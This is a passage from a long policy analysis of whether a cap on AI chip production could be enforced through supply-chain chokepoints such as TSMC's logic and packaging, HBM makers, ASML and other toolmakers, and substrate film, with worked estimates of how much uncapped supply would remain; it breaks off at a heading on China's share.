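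TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* reports that Taiwanese analysts expect Intel's planned EMIB-T capacity to be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. The 2028 figure would be 15 to 20% of TSMC's capacity, by the estimates in the table. But the four designers used only about 45,000 CoWoS wafers a month for their 2025 chips, and Intel alone could package roughly that many by 2028. A regulator who wanted to return output to its 2025 level could therefore not rely on controlling TSMC's packaging lines alone.

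Intel may not reach those numbers on time. 陳, in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU棄用台積電CoWoS 轉投英特爾EMIB-T封裝*, notes that Intel has yet to prove EMIB-T's yield in volume production, and that Google could go back to CoWoS if there is a long delay. Google would also still depend on TSMC for logic, since TSMC makes the dies for the TPUs now in production. A designer therefore can't use Intel's packaging to get around a cap on TSMC's logic unless it also moves the dies to another foundry.

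The specialist assembly firms are further from replacing TSMC. The largest, Taiwan's ASE, which owns SPIL, has previously done some CoWoS work for TSMC. The analysts in the *United Daily News* report say its current advanced packaging projects are Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice server processors and Broadcom's switch chips. None of these is an AI accelerator. The analysts expect ASE to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, up from their earlier forecast of 30,000.

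If ASE could switch all those lines to accelerators, it would more than double the packaging capacity outside TSMC in 2027. It probably could not switch them all, because attaching HBM requires denser wiring than many server processors need, and each new chip has to pass lengthy tests. Even so, a regulator would have to include some of ASE's capacity when estimating how many chips firms outside the cap could make.

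Amkor, an American assembly firm, has already packaged Nvidia H200s intended for China, according to Chiam and colleagues, who don't say how many. TSMC has also hired Amkor to provide CoWoS-compatible packaging in the United States. The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York* reports that The Register expects Amkor's US site to open in 2028 and TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona to open in 2029.

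GlobalFoundries announced a five-year, $2 billion contract on 8 October 2026 to make silicon interposers for CoWoS at its fab in Malta, New York. Volume production should start to rise in the first half of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* describes the firm as a subcontractor making parts to TSMC's customers' designs. The contract does not cover attaching the logic and memory or testing the finished package, and the companies have not disclosed how many interposers GlobalFoundries will make. If TSMC complied with a cap, it could order fewer interposers. The main risk to the cap is that GlobalFoundries, having learned to make interposers, could later sell them to other packaging firms.

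All these firms need equipment before they can expand. In July, Chen put delivery times for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more, and Tom's Hardware reported in October that they had risen to as much as eight months, from three to six. Newer chips also occupy testing equipment for longer. Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as Hopper chips did, and Rubin could take seven times as long. A firm that began expanding on the day a cap took effect would therefore add little capacity in the first year.

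By 2028, though, packaging may no longer limit firms outside the cap. If the forecasts for Intel and ASE are right, the two could process around a million wafers a year. At the 2025 ratio of packaging wafers to logic wafers, packaging the dies from all 335,000 logic wafers made outside the cap would take about 450,000 wafers, a little under half of that capacity. The uncapped supply would then depend mainly on how many good AI dies Samsung and Intel could make. A cap meant to last beyond 2028 would need to include at least Samsung, and probably Intel.

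### What a cap on logic would hit

AI chips are also taking up a growing share of TSMC's own logic production. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will account for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving to 3 nm, and phone makers are starting to move on to 2 nm. The estimates count ordinary processors and networking chips for AI servers as well as accelerators, so they are not directly comparable with Epoch's 12% for 2025, which covers only accelerators and includes the 5 nm family.

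This would make a simple cap on wafers more effective. In 2025 AI designers could have kept their full supply under such a cap by outbidding phone makers. But if a regulator halved TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, AI products would get at most 58% of their planned wafers, even if every phone and PC maker gave up its share.

Designers could get around a cap on 3 nm alone by continuing to make older designs on 5 nm lines or by moving sooner to 2 nm, which AMD already plans to use for the main computing dies in its MI400. A cap on logic would have to cover every process on which TSMC can make competitive AI chips, and regulators would have to add new processes as TSMC introduced them.

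A cap that applied only to AI wafers would spare phones and PCs, but it would require checks on how TSMC used each wafer, because TSMC could convert a lot of its other production to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone chips will use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. A quarter of those wafers would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, if memory and packaging were available.

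AI's growth also reduces the share of demand that the other foundries could meet. TSMC shipped about 385,000 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI cites. At that rate for a full year, AI's share of just under 60% would be roughly 900,000 wafers in 2026, before counting the Blackwell chips that TSMC still makes on its 5 nm family. The 335,000 outside wafers that could have covered 83% of the four designers' needs in 2025 would cover less than 40% of that 2026 total. TSMC's compliance would therefore remove a larger share of AI chip production in 2026 than it would have a year earlier. That would help a regulator slow further growth but not return production to 2025 levels, because the other foundries could still supply the same number of wafers.

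## Could the three makers of high-bandwidth memory cap supply instead?

Samsung, Intel and the assembly firms could eventually replace much of TSMC's logic chip production and packaging, but the AI chips they made would still need memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so a cap on these three could hold after a cap on TSMC alone had stopped working. But three companies would have to comply instead of one, and some AI chips use other kinds of memory.

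### How HBM is made, and why so few firms make it

Ordinary DRAM sits on separate chips that reach the processor through fairly narrow channels on the circuit board. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that manufacturers make HBM by stacking DRAM dies and connecting them with through-silicon vias, tiny wires that run vertically through the dies. A logic die at the base of the stack passes data to and from the processor. The stack sits right next to the processor on the interposer, so the connections are short and many more of them fit.

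AI chips need high-bandwidth memory because processors have sped up much more than memory has, and expensive processors sit idle when memory can't deliver data fast enough. *Total Recall*, a report by the investment bank William Blair, estimates that processors' computing speed has tripled every two years over the last two decades. The bandwidth of DRAM, the amount of data it can deliver per second, has grown by a factor of only 1.6 every two years.

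To sell HBM, a firm first has to make good DRAM, which can take more than 1,000 process steps over 12 to 16 weeks. According to Valyu's history of the industry, half a century of price wars, recessions and bankruptcies left only three large DRAM makers. Stacking the DRAM into HBM then compounds any faults. If each layer of a 12-layer stack has a 99% chance of working, 89% of stacks will work. At 95% per layer, only 54% will. Chip designers also test each maker's HBM before they approve it for a particular chip. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2025) identified yield and certification as the main limits on supply in the near term.

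### How the shares moved in 2026

Counterpoint Research measures shares by revenue:

| Share of HBM revenue | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 57% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 22% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 21% | 18% |

Samsung's share of the HBM market rose 12 percentage points in one quarter, as the industry began moving to HBM4, the sixth generation. Samsung began shipping HBM4 commercially in February 2026. It used a newer DRAM process than its rivals and made the base dies in its own 4 nm foundry, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A technical problem delayed SK Hynix's mass production of HBM4 to the third quarter, according to TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026). HBM4 probably explains only part of Samsung's gain, though, because Counterpoint says most HBM revenue still came from the previous generation,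 HBM3E.

The ranking may change again, as Samsung could overtake SK Hynix in 2027, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung could become HBM market share leader in 2027*. Micron had sold more than $1 billion of HBM4 by June and wants to raise its HBM share to near its share of all DRAM, which was about 22%, according to 김 in *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중*. These changes make no difference to a cap that covers all three makers, but if a cap covers only the two Korean firms, Micron's output determines how much HBM falls outside it.

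### Why HBM is a selective place to cap

Unlike advanced logic, HBM has few uses outside AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply by value in 2025. Their share was about 66% in 2024, but Chinese companies were then also buying HBM for AI chips such as Huawei's Ascend. An analyst at KB Securities expects Nvidia, Google and AMD alone to account for 88% of demand in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits*.

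A cap on HBM might even help phone and PC makers. HBM and ordinary DRAM are made on the same production lines, so making less HBM would leave more wafers for ordinary DRAM. Ordinary DRAM became scarce as memory makers moved those lines to HBM, and S&P Global (2026) gives a consensus forecast that Samsung's revenue per bit of ordinary DRAM would rise 116% in 2026.

By the second half of 2025, HBM was also the input that limited AI chip output. Epoch AI estimates the four designers' share of HBM supply at 97% in the last quarter of that year, though the figure depends heavily on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory. Memory rose from 52% of the four's spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Epoch AI says the later figure could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all its cost estimates are wrong in the least favourable directions at once.

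Chip designers are now changing their plans to use less memory. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that since the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia has been considering smaller memory stacks for its Rubin Ultra chip because of the shortage. This is better evidence that memory limited output than its high share of cost, which may be high because newer chips carry more memory.

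### From gigabits to AI chips

The memory makers don't publish full production figures, so any conversion into chips is rough. Megaobzor's *Ситуация с памятью в 2027 году станет гораздо хуже*, citing the *Business Times*, puts expected 2026 shipments at 18 billion gigabytes for SK Hynix and 12 billion for Samsung, but the unit must be gigabits, which are an eighth of the size. GMT8 Press' *Samsung Electronics' HBM shipments in 2026* (2026) puts Samsung's expected shipments for the year at more than 10 billion gigabits.

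If Micron ships another 6 billion gigabits, in line with its recent share of revenue, the world total is 36 billion gigabits, or 4.5 billion gigabytes. *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026) reports an average 2026 price of $1.67 per gigabit. At that price, this output would sell for about $60 billion. The market was worth $35 billion in 2025, so the total is at least plausible.

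Dividing HBM output by the memory in one chip gives the largest number of chips that the output could support. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB and its older H200 has 141 GB. The table does not account for any HBM made in China or the few percent of memory lost in packaging.

| Makers that stop supplying | HBM left, billion GB | Enough for B300s | Or enough for H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 15.6 million | 31.9 million |
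| SK Hynix | 2.25 | 7.8 million | 16.0 million |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | 0.75 | 2.6 million | 5.3 million |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only SK Hynix, the largest maker, stopped production, the other two would still make nearly as much HBM as the whole world made in 2025. Dividing the value of the 2025 market by the 2026 price gives about 2.6 billion gigabytes, but the true amount was probably a little lower because HBM prices were higher in 2025.

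A cap would more likely reduce production than stop it. Suppose a regulator wanted to halve world HBM output to 2.25 billion gigabytes, and Micron refused to take part. Micron would supply 0.75 billion, so SK Hynix and Samsung would have to cut their combined output by 60%, to 1.5 billion, while Micron kept all of its HBM business and sold at higher prices.

### How fast could a maker outside the cap expand?

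Micron would also have a strong incentive to make more. HBM will take about 22% of the three makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). If Micron is near that average, switching all its other DRAM lines to HBM could multiply its HBM output by about 4.5, to 27 billion gigabits a year, or three-quarters of what all three firms are making in 2026.

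Micron couldn't do this quickly. It would need more equipment to make the vias and stack the dies, and Sean reports that stacking capacity grows far more slowly than prices. Even with the equipment ready, making the DRAM wafers alone takes three to four months, and customers would have to approve any new product.

Samsung's expansion is a better guide to how fast Micron would likely grow. A Samsung vice president said the company planned to more than triple its HBM capacity in 2026, according to GMT8 Press, and TrendForce relays a similar forecast for its HBM sales. If Micron grew as fast, it would make 18 billion gigabits a year, enough for 7.8 million B300s. Samsung and Micron together make that much now, so within about a year a cap on the two Korean makers would leave at least as much supply uncapped as a cap on SK Hynix alone would today.

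Micron might need longer than Samsung did, because it is smaller and has less capacity to convert. According to 김, Micron's new packaging plant in Singapore will start adding to its HBM output in the first half of 2027, and its new DRAM plant in Taiwan will ship its first products in mid-2027. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* projects little relief from SK Hynix's new plants until at least late 2027. A cap that only the two Korean makers followed would therefore probably hold for several months, but a longer one would need Micron too.

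Memory makers already shift production between HBM and ordinary DRAM in response to prices and delays. SK Hynix switched some capacity to memory for servers and phones when its HBM4 was late. TrendForce estimates that a wafer of HBM has earned less than a wafer of server memory since early 2026, and expects makers to divide their lines according to the HBM prices they can negotiate for 2027. A cap would raise the price of HBM, which would encourage any maker outside the cap to switch lines to it.

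If all three complied, few other firms could convert DRAM lines to HBM. Taiwan's Nanya, Winbond and PSMC concentrate on older processes, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. China's CXMT is the main exception, and the amount of HBM supply outside the cap would depend largely on how soon it could make HBM in volume.

### Stretching the memory across more chips

Designers could also put less memory in each chip. Nvidia had planned to use 12-layer stacks in Rubin Ultra, and its alternatives include 8-layer stacks. An 8-layer stack uses a third fewer DRAM dies, so the same number of dies would make 50% more stacks. If nothing else changed, a chip's memory would fall from 384 GB to 256 GB.

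Stacks with fewer layers hold less data but don't necessarily deliver it more slowly, because the connections to the processor run through the base of the stack. Each stack still needs a base die, however, and TrendForce expects 8-layer stacks to cost 10 to 20% more per gigabit, according to UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%*. Holding a large model would also take more chips.

The computing power a memory cap allows therefore depends on the chip. All 4.5 billion gigabytes would support 31.9 million H200s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s. By Nvidia's specifications, the B300 is about 2.3 times as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the 15.6 million B300s that the same memory would support would equal about 36 million H100s. If designers went back to the H100, which has only 80 GB, the memory would be enough for 56 million chips. Under a cap in gigabytes, world computing power could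 vary by a factor of about 1.8, even among chips Nvidia has already sold. A regulator could narrow that range by setting a memory allowance for each chip design.

Higher prices already push designers to use less memory per chip. At TrendForce's average prices, 288 GB of HBM costs about $3,800 in 2026 and will cost about $8,500 in 2027. A cap would raise the price further, and designers would probably respond by cutting memory until the loss in performance outweighed the gain from making more chips.

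### Could designers do without HBM?

Some AI chips contain no HBM at all. They use GDDR, which is the memory in graphics cards, or LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, or they keep data in memory built into the logic die itself. The manufacturers' specifications show how different these products are:

| Memory | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB per second |
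| GDDR | Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB per second |
| LPDDR | Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB | not published |
| On-chip | Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB per second |

Bandwidth matters most when a language model is writing its answer. If the model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read them all from memory each time. If they fill 80 GB, a B300 can read them 100 times a second and the GDDR card about 22 times. Either chip can use each reading to serve many users at once, but the B300 keeps its advantage.

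Processing a long prompt takes less memory bandwidth per token than generating text, because the chip can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights. In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip designed for this task with 128 GB of GDDR. GDDR is therefore a realistic replacement for HBM in part of inference (running a finished model).

Training is harder to move to chips without high-bandwidth memory. It commonly needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1,120 GB, before counting intermediate results. That would require four B300s or twelve of the GDDR cards. The cards also lack the fast direct links that connect Nvidia's data-centre chips, so they would spend more time exchanging data. Developers could still train large models on them, but more slowly and at greater cost. LPDDR offers plenty of capacity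 but lower bandwidth, and Qualcomm designed its LPDDR-based AI200 for inference.

On-chip memory is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. The WSE-3 is a single chip the size of a whole wafer, yet it holds less than a sixth as much data as a B300's HBM. If the four big designers had turned all 400,000 of their 2025 logic wafers into such chips, the total capacity would have been about 18 million gigabytes, or 0.4% of the HBM in the 2026 example. For training, Cerebras works around the limited capacity by keeping the parameters in separate memory and streaming them to the chip. The start-up Groq used chips with only 230 megabytes of memory each, so a 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them. Nvidia still found the approach promising enough for inference to license Groq's technology in December 2025.

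Manufacturers don't publish unit sales for AI chips without HBM, so it is hard to say how much of the AI computing power sold in 2026 came from them. The big designers' choices suggest that they still see no good general replacement for HBM. TrendForce reports that custom AI chips, such as those Google and Amazon design, are moving from 96 or 192 GB of HBM to 216 or 288 GB in 2026. For 2027, designers are responding to the shortage by using shorter HBM stacks rather than switching to other memory. More designers would switch if they faced a cap that they expected to last.

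A cap on HBM would make that switch easier, because the same three firms also make GDDR and LPDDR. HBM needs three to four times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, according to TrendForce figures that Sean reports. If a cap halved HBM output, the freed production lines could make 7 to 9 billion gigabytes of ordinary memory a year. LPDDR is scarce enough in 2026 that Nvidia has halved the amount in one of its server modules, but a cap on HBM would relieve that shortage.

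Chips with GDDR or LPDDR also don't need CoWoS, since their memory can sit on an ordinary circuit board. They would escape a cap on advanced packaging as well as one on HBM. Regulators could extend the memory cap to GDDR and LPDDR sold for AI chips, but they would have to check who bought the memory and for what, because most of it goes into phones, PCs and game consoles.

If all three makers complied, a cap on HBM would firmly limit the supply of the chips that developers now use to train large models. It would limit total computing power less firmly, because designers could immediately spread the memory across more chips by putting less on each and, over a few years, move much of inference to chips without HBM. Those chips would still need logic dies, most of which only TSMC can make at present, so a regulator who also wanted to limit inference would need TSMC's compliance.

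## What could suppliers of chipmaking tools and materials add?

TSMC and the three memory makers depend on other firms for their machines, spare parts and chemicals. If those suppliers joined a cap, they could stop chipmakers from adding capacity by withholding new machines, though existing plants would keep running. They could also cut the output of existing plants by withholding service, spare parts or consumables (materials that a plant uses up).

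### How soon would each take effect?

According to Heise's *Lithography systems*, chips from a new production line reach the shops more than a year after the lithography machine arrives. If ASML stopped deliveries in January 2027, capacity would keep growing for most of that year as chipmakers started up the machines they received in 2026. Output would begin to fall behind plan in 2028.

Existing machines can also run for decades. ASML introduced its PAS 5500 in the early 1990s, and nearly all of these machines are still in use, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025. But they need support, and ASML aims to keep them running until at least 2035 by redesigning electronic parts that its suppliers have stopped making and reconstructing lost documentation.

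EUV machines need far more maintenance. They produce light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and the tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so technicians have to clean or replace it. If ASML withdrew its engineers and parts, output would probably start to fall within weeks or months as machines failed one by one. That estimate is inferred from how the machines work, since no chipmaker is known to have tried running a fleet of them without ASML.

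Chipmakers could delay the decline by using their stocks of spare parts and their own technicians. ASML's listed business risks include customers doing more of the servicing themselves or hiring other firms. American rules already limit the support that US persons may give to advanced fabs in China, yet SMIC has made 7 nm chips. This is weak evidence about how well fabs could maintain EUV machines without outside support, because SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and the rules restrict only some services.

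Cutting off consumables could stop a plant sooner. One of these is photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a fab applies before each printing step, dozens of times per wafer. A fab that ran out could not finish the wafers already on its lines, so its output would stop soon afterward. Chipmakers rarely disclose how much photoresist they hold, but it degrades in storage, so they probably have enough for months at most.

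### ASML and the firms it depends on

Besides its monopoly in EUV, ASML has about 83% of the lithography market overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML recognised revenue on the sale of 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to its *Financial performance*. Four were High-NA models, which print finer patterns and which chipmakers have so far used mostly for development.

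If EUV deliveries stopped, chipmakers could still buy more DUV machines. The most capable of these, called immersion machines, still print most of the layers on every advanced chip. ASML expects to ship about 130 of them in 2026, according to an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen quoted in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026). Canon and Nikon also make DUV machines, but only Nikon competes with ASML in the immersion type. Nikon had 9% of the market in the data Lin uses, which dates from around 2021. Halting deliveries of both EUV and immersion machines would therefore require two firms to comply, ASML and Nikon.

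ASML has about 5,100 suppliers and often buys a component from only one, because EUV parts are so specialised that a second source would cost too much. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is the only supplier of ASML's lenses and mirrors. ASML says that Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build, and that ASML would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce for a long time. Another German firm, Trumpf, makes the lasers that power the EUV light source.

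Any one of these three firms could therefore stop the supply of new EUV machines. Compliance by Zeiss or Trumpf would add little while ASML followed the cap, but it would help if ASML broke its promise, because ASML could then finish only the machines for which it already had optics and lasers.

### A worked example: a year without EUV machines

ASML plans to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It intends to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, which implies about 85 and 110 machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In October 2026, ASML said that its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand and that it was looking for ways to build more in 2028, as RTTNews' *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook* (2026) reports.

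A published count of the EUV machines in use is hard to find. The example below assumes 300 at the end of 2025, roughly the number ASML had sold since 2018. It also assumes that chipmakers retire none, and it leaves out future High-NA machines.

| Deliveries of EUV machines | In use, end of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 365 | 450 | 560 |
| Held at 65 a year | 365 | 430 | 495 |
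| None in 2027, then 110 in 2028 | 365 | 365 | 475 |
| None in 2027 or 2028 | 365 | 365 | 365 |

A year without deliveries would leave chipmakers with 19% fewer machines than planned at the end of 2027. That figure depends little on how many machines they had at the end of 2025, since it would be 21% if they had 250 and 17% if they had 350. After two years without deliveries, they would be 35% short. Because new lines take over a year to start producing chips, each shortfall would reduce the supply of chips about a year after the date in the table.

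The loss of printing capacity would be somewhat larger than the loss of machines, because new machines are faster. ASML's current model, the NXE:3800E, prints up to 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for its predecessor. If the original 300 machines averaged 160 wafers an hour and all later ones ran at 230, a year without deliveries would remove 24% of planned capacity.

A halt in 2027 would probably deprive memory makers of a larger share of their planned EUV machines than logic makers. In the third quarter of 2026, logic makers accounted for 54% of ASML's equipment revenue and memory makers for 46%, according to Tom's Hardware. Those shares cover all of ASML's equipment, but if they also applied to EUV machines, the halt would deprive logic makers of about 46 machines and memory makers of about 39. Memory makers started using EUV later, so they already own fewer machines. If they owned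 a quarter of the 300 machines at the end of 2025, they would end 2027 with 27% fewer than planned, and logic makers with 15% fewer.

However, a shortage of EUV machines would not reduce memory output in proportion. Memory makers use EUV for only some layers and can print more of those layers with DUV machines, though this takes extra steps. Micron made its HBM3E memory without EUV.

Chipmakers could also get more from their existing EUV machines by buying upgrades from ASML that make them faster. Demand for these upgrades is strong. ASML's sales of service and upgrades rose from €2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (ASML 2026) to €3.3 billion in the third, about €400 million more than it had forecast. Tom's Hardware attributes the difference largely to upgrades. If upgrades made all 365 machines in the example 10% faster, they would add as much capacity as about 36 more machines, or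 over two-fifths of the missing deliveries. A halt on equipment would therefore have to cover upgrades as well as new machines.

### The other toolmakers

A new production line also needs machines to add layers of material, etch patterns into them and check the result. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an older brief on China's dependence on foreign tools, treats lithography as the main chokepoint and these other machines as secondary ones. Four companies lead these markets: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Their shares vary by type of machine. Lin gives these figures, again from around 2021:

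| Machine | Main makers | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist coating | Tokyo Electron, Screen | 96% |
| Copper plating (electrochemical coating) | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 100% |
| Plasma deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 91% |
| Physical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, KLA | 92% |
| Etching conductors | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 84% |
| Etching insulators | Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | 96% |

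Several pairs of firms could block most new lines even if ASML did not take part. Applied Materials and Lam Research made all the copper-plating machines, which chipmakers use to form the wiring in a chip. Tokyo Electron and Screen, both Japanese, could do nearly the same by withholding machines that coat wafers with photoresist. KLA is best known for inspection machines, which find faults in partly finished wafers. Without new ones, a chipmaker could still run a new line but would struggle to reach good yields. ASML also sells some inspection machines, so a refusal by KLA alone would do less damage than a refusal by both firms.

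These are shares of sales, and a firm with a small share might expand if the leaders stopped selling. China's AMEC already makes etching machines that TSMC uses on its 7 nm and 5 nm lines, although not for the finest features. A cap that relied on the leaders would therefore be less secure than one that relied on ASML, which has no rival in EUV. The leaders' cooperation matters more for keeping existing lines running, because their machines also need service and parts, and a plant usually has far more of them than lithography machines.

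Restricting the supply of some of these machines could also help close gaps left by caps on TSMC and the memory makers. If Micron stayed outside a memory cap, it would need more machines for making vias and stacking dies before it could switch much of its ordinary DRAM production to HBM. If toolmakers refused to supply them, Micron's HBM output would stay close to the capacity it already had or was about to install. In the earlier example for 2026, that would leave about 0.75 billion gigabytes a year uncapped, compared with more than twice that if Micron grew as fast as Samsung.

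The same approach could slow the growth of packaging at Intel and ASE, whose planned lines would weaken a cap on TSMC from about 2028. At current delivery times, many of the machines needed for 2028 probably haven't been delivered yet. ASML entered this market in 2025, when it shipped its first lithography machine for advanced packaging, which it says is up to four times as productive as existing ones.

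### Materials, and Ajinomoto's share of substrate film

A few Japanese firms make many of the materials for advanced chips. Hoya and AGC supply nearly all EUV mask blanks, the coated plates on which mask makers write a chip's layout. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm are among the main makers of advanced photoresist. According to Lin's figures, Japan supplied 53% of finished advanced photomasks, the United States 40% and Taiwan 7%.

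Withholding mask blanks would block new chip designs first, because a foundry can keep using the masks it has for existing ones. Withholding photoresist would affect every design at once, but several firms make it, and all the important ones would have to comply. Deloitte also lists specialty gases, such as silane, and minerals, such as gallium and germanium, as possible chokepoints. China could restrict some raw materials itself. In 2025 it introduced export controls on rare earths, which ASML needs for the magnets in its machines, then suspended the controls until November 2026.

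The most concentrated material market may be for the insulating film in package substrates, the wiring boards at the base of chip packages. Manufacturers build substrates up in layers separated by film, and most use Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), from the Japanese food company Ajinomoto. News reports commonly put its market share at 95%, a figure that appears to come from the company. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026), a digest of a company presentation, gives "over 95%". The market research report *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)* says that Ajinomoto discloses a share above 95% of insulating films for high-performance semiconductors.

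Ajinomoto's market share is a company claim that no independent count seems to confirm. Reports differ on what it measures. TrendForce, citing the broadcaster TV Asahi, describes it as a share of the ABF market, which isn't very informative because ABF is Ajinomoto's own brand. Diamond Online gives about 95% of the insulating layers in semiconductor packages, which is more useful because it includes competing products.

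Ajinomoto makes the film, called ABF, at two Japanese plants, in Kawasaki and Gunma. It plans to start building a third in 2028 and open it in 2032. Replacing the film would be difficult. DigitalToday's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material* quotes the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who expects that even if packaging firms adopt glass, the most discussed alternative, by 2028, they will use it alongside ABF.

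Limiting film would block some ways around the other caps. Intel's EMIB packages, TSMC's CoWoS packages and ordinary graphics processors all use substrates made with this kind of film. Designers who switched to Intel's packaging, or replaced HBM with the memory used in graphics cards, would still need it. In principle, Ajinomoto alone could limit nearly all AI chips, including many that a cap on HBM would miss.

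The 5% of film that other makers produce could supply a large share of AI chips, because their designers could buy film that would otherwise have gone into PCs, servers and network equipment. If AI chips needed 10% of the world's film, that 5% would be enough for half of them. Ajinomoto sells to substrate makers rather than chipmakers, so its sales records would not show how much of its film ends up in AI chips. A halt would take effect only after substrate makers had used up their film and packaging firms had used up their substrates. Finished chips would keep shipping for about two months after that.

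### Who would bear the shortage?

The same problem affects almost every tool and material. Stopping EUV deliveries to limit AI chips would also limit processors for phones and PCs, and AI companies could often outbid the makers of those products, as they could under a cap on all advanced wafers. In 2025, AI's share of advanced logic was small enough that other buyers could have absorbed all of a 15% shortfall in planned capacity. Chiam and colleagues forecast that AI products will fill most of TSMC's 3 nm lines in 2027. A large shortage there would then affect AI products too, but phones and PCs would probably still lose supply first.

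Memory makers could likewise protect HBM output by cutting production of ordinary DRAM even further, so phone and PC makers would again pay more. A direct cap on HBM would instead ease their memory costs.

A halt to EUV would have little effect on carmakers, because most of their chips come from older production lines. But toolmakers would do carmakers serious harm if they withheld DUV machines, etching machines or service from the whole industry. ASML says that machines like the PAS 5500 produce about two-thirds of the components in the latest smartphones, and that cars rely on the same kind of mature technology.

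Suppliers could reduce this damage by linking deliveries to each buyer's AI chip output. ASML would deliver machines to a foundry or memory maker only while that buyer stayed within its AI chip allowance, and Lam Research and Applied Materials could attach the same condition to their tools and spare parts. ASML has few customers, and its two largest accounted for 38% of sales in 2025. But someone would still have to check how many wafers a foundry used for AI chips, which requires much the same inspections as capping the chipmakers directly. Withholding deliveries would therefore mainly serve as a penalty for breaking the cap.

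### If a chipmaker leaves the cap

The penalty matters most if a chipmaker, or the country it operates in, later withdraws. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips. According to If Anyone Builds It, a website that carries the draft with explanatory notes, sales of AI chips between member countries would normally be approved, but sales of equipment would have no such presumption. Members could not sell chips or equipment to countries outside the treaty.

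MIRI's reason is that AI chips usually last only a few years, so a country that withdrew from the treaty with a large stock of them would have an advantage that soon faded, whereas factories could go on making new chips for many years. MIRI particularly worries that a country might join the treaty, use its membership to build an AI chip supply chain, and then leave.

Limits on equipment would reduce what such a country could take with it. In the worked example, if EUV deliveries stopped for two years, the industry would have 365 machines at the end of 2028 instead of 560. A foundry whose share of the total stayed the same would leave with 35% fewer machines than it had planned. It would also have to keep them running without ASML's parts or engineers.

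For the first few months, though, the chipmaker could still increase its AI output sharply by switching lines from phone chips, and limits on past deliveries would not prevent this. Until the loss of service and consumables began to reduce its output, only the memory and packaging it could obtain would limit it. Over several years, it might also buy from new toolmakers, most likely Chinese ones.

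The threat of losing future machines could still discourage a chipmaker from leaving the cap. ASML is already taking orders for 2028, and some customers want to reserve machines for 2029 and 2030. A foundry that lost its place in that queue would fall behind its rivals for years, even if it later rejoined.

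## How much supply could escape through China's chipmakers and new entrants?

If every chipmaker and supplier in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands complied with a cap and no Chinese firm did, the uncapped supply would be small at first. Chinese firms will make roughly 3 to 5% of the world's new AI computing power in 2026, partly with foreign memory that a cap would cut off. The uncapped supply could be large by 2030, because China's memory makers plan to expand many times over and the cap would hold down everyone else's output.

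### China's share in 2026

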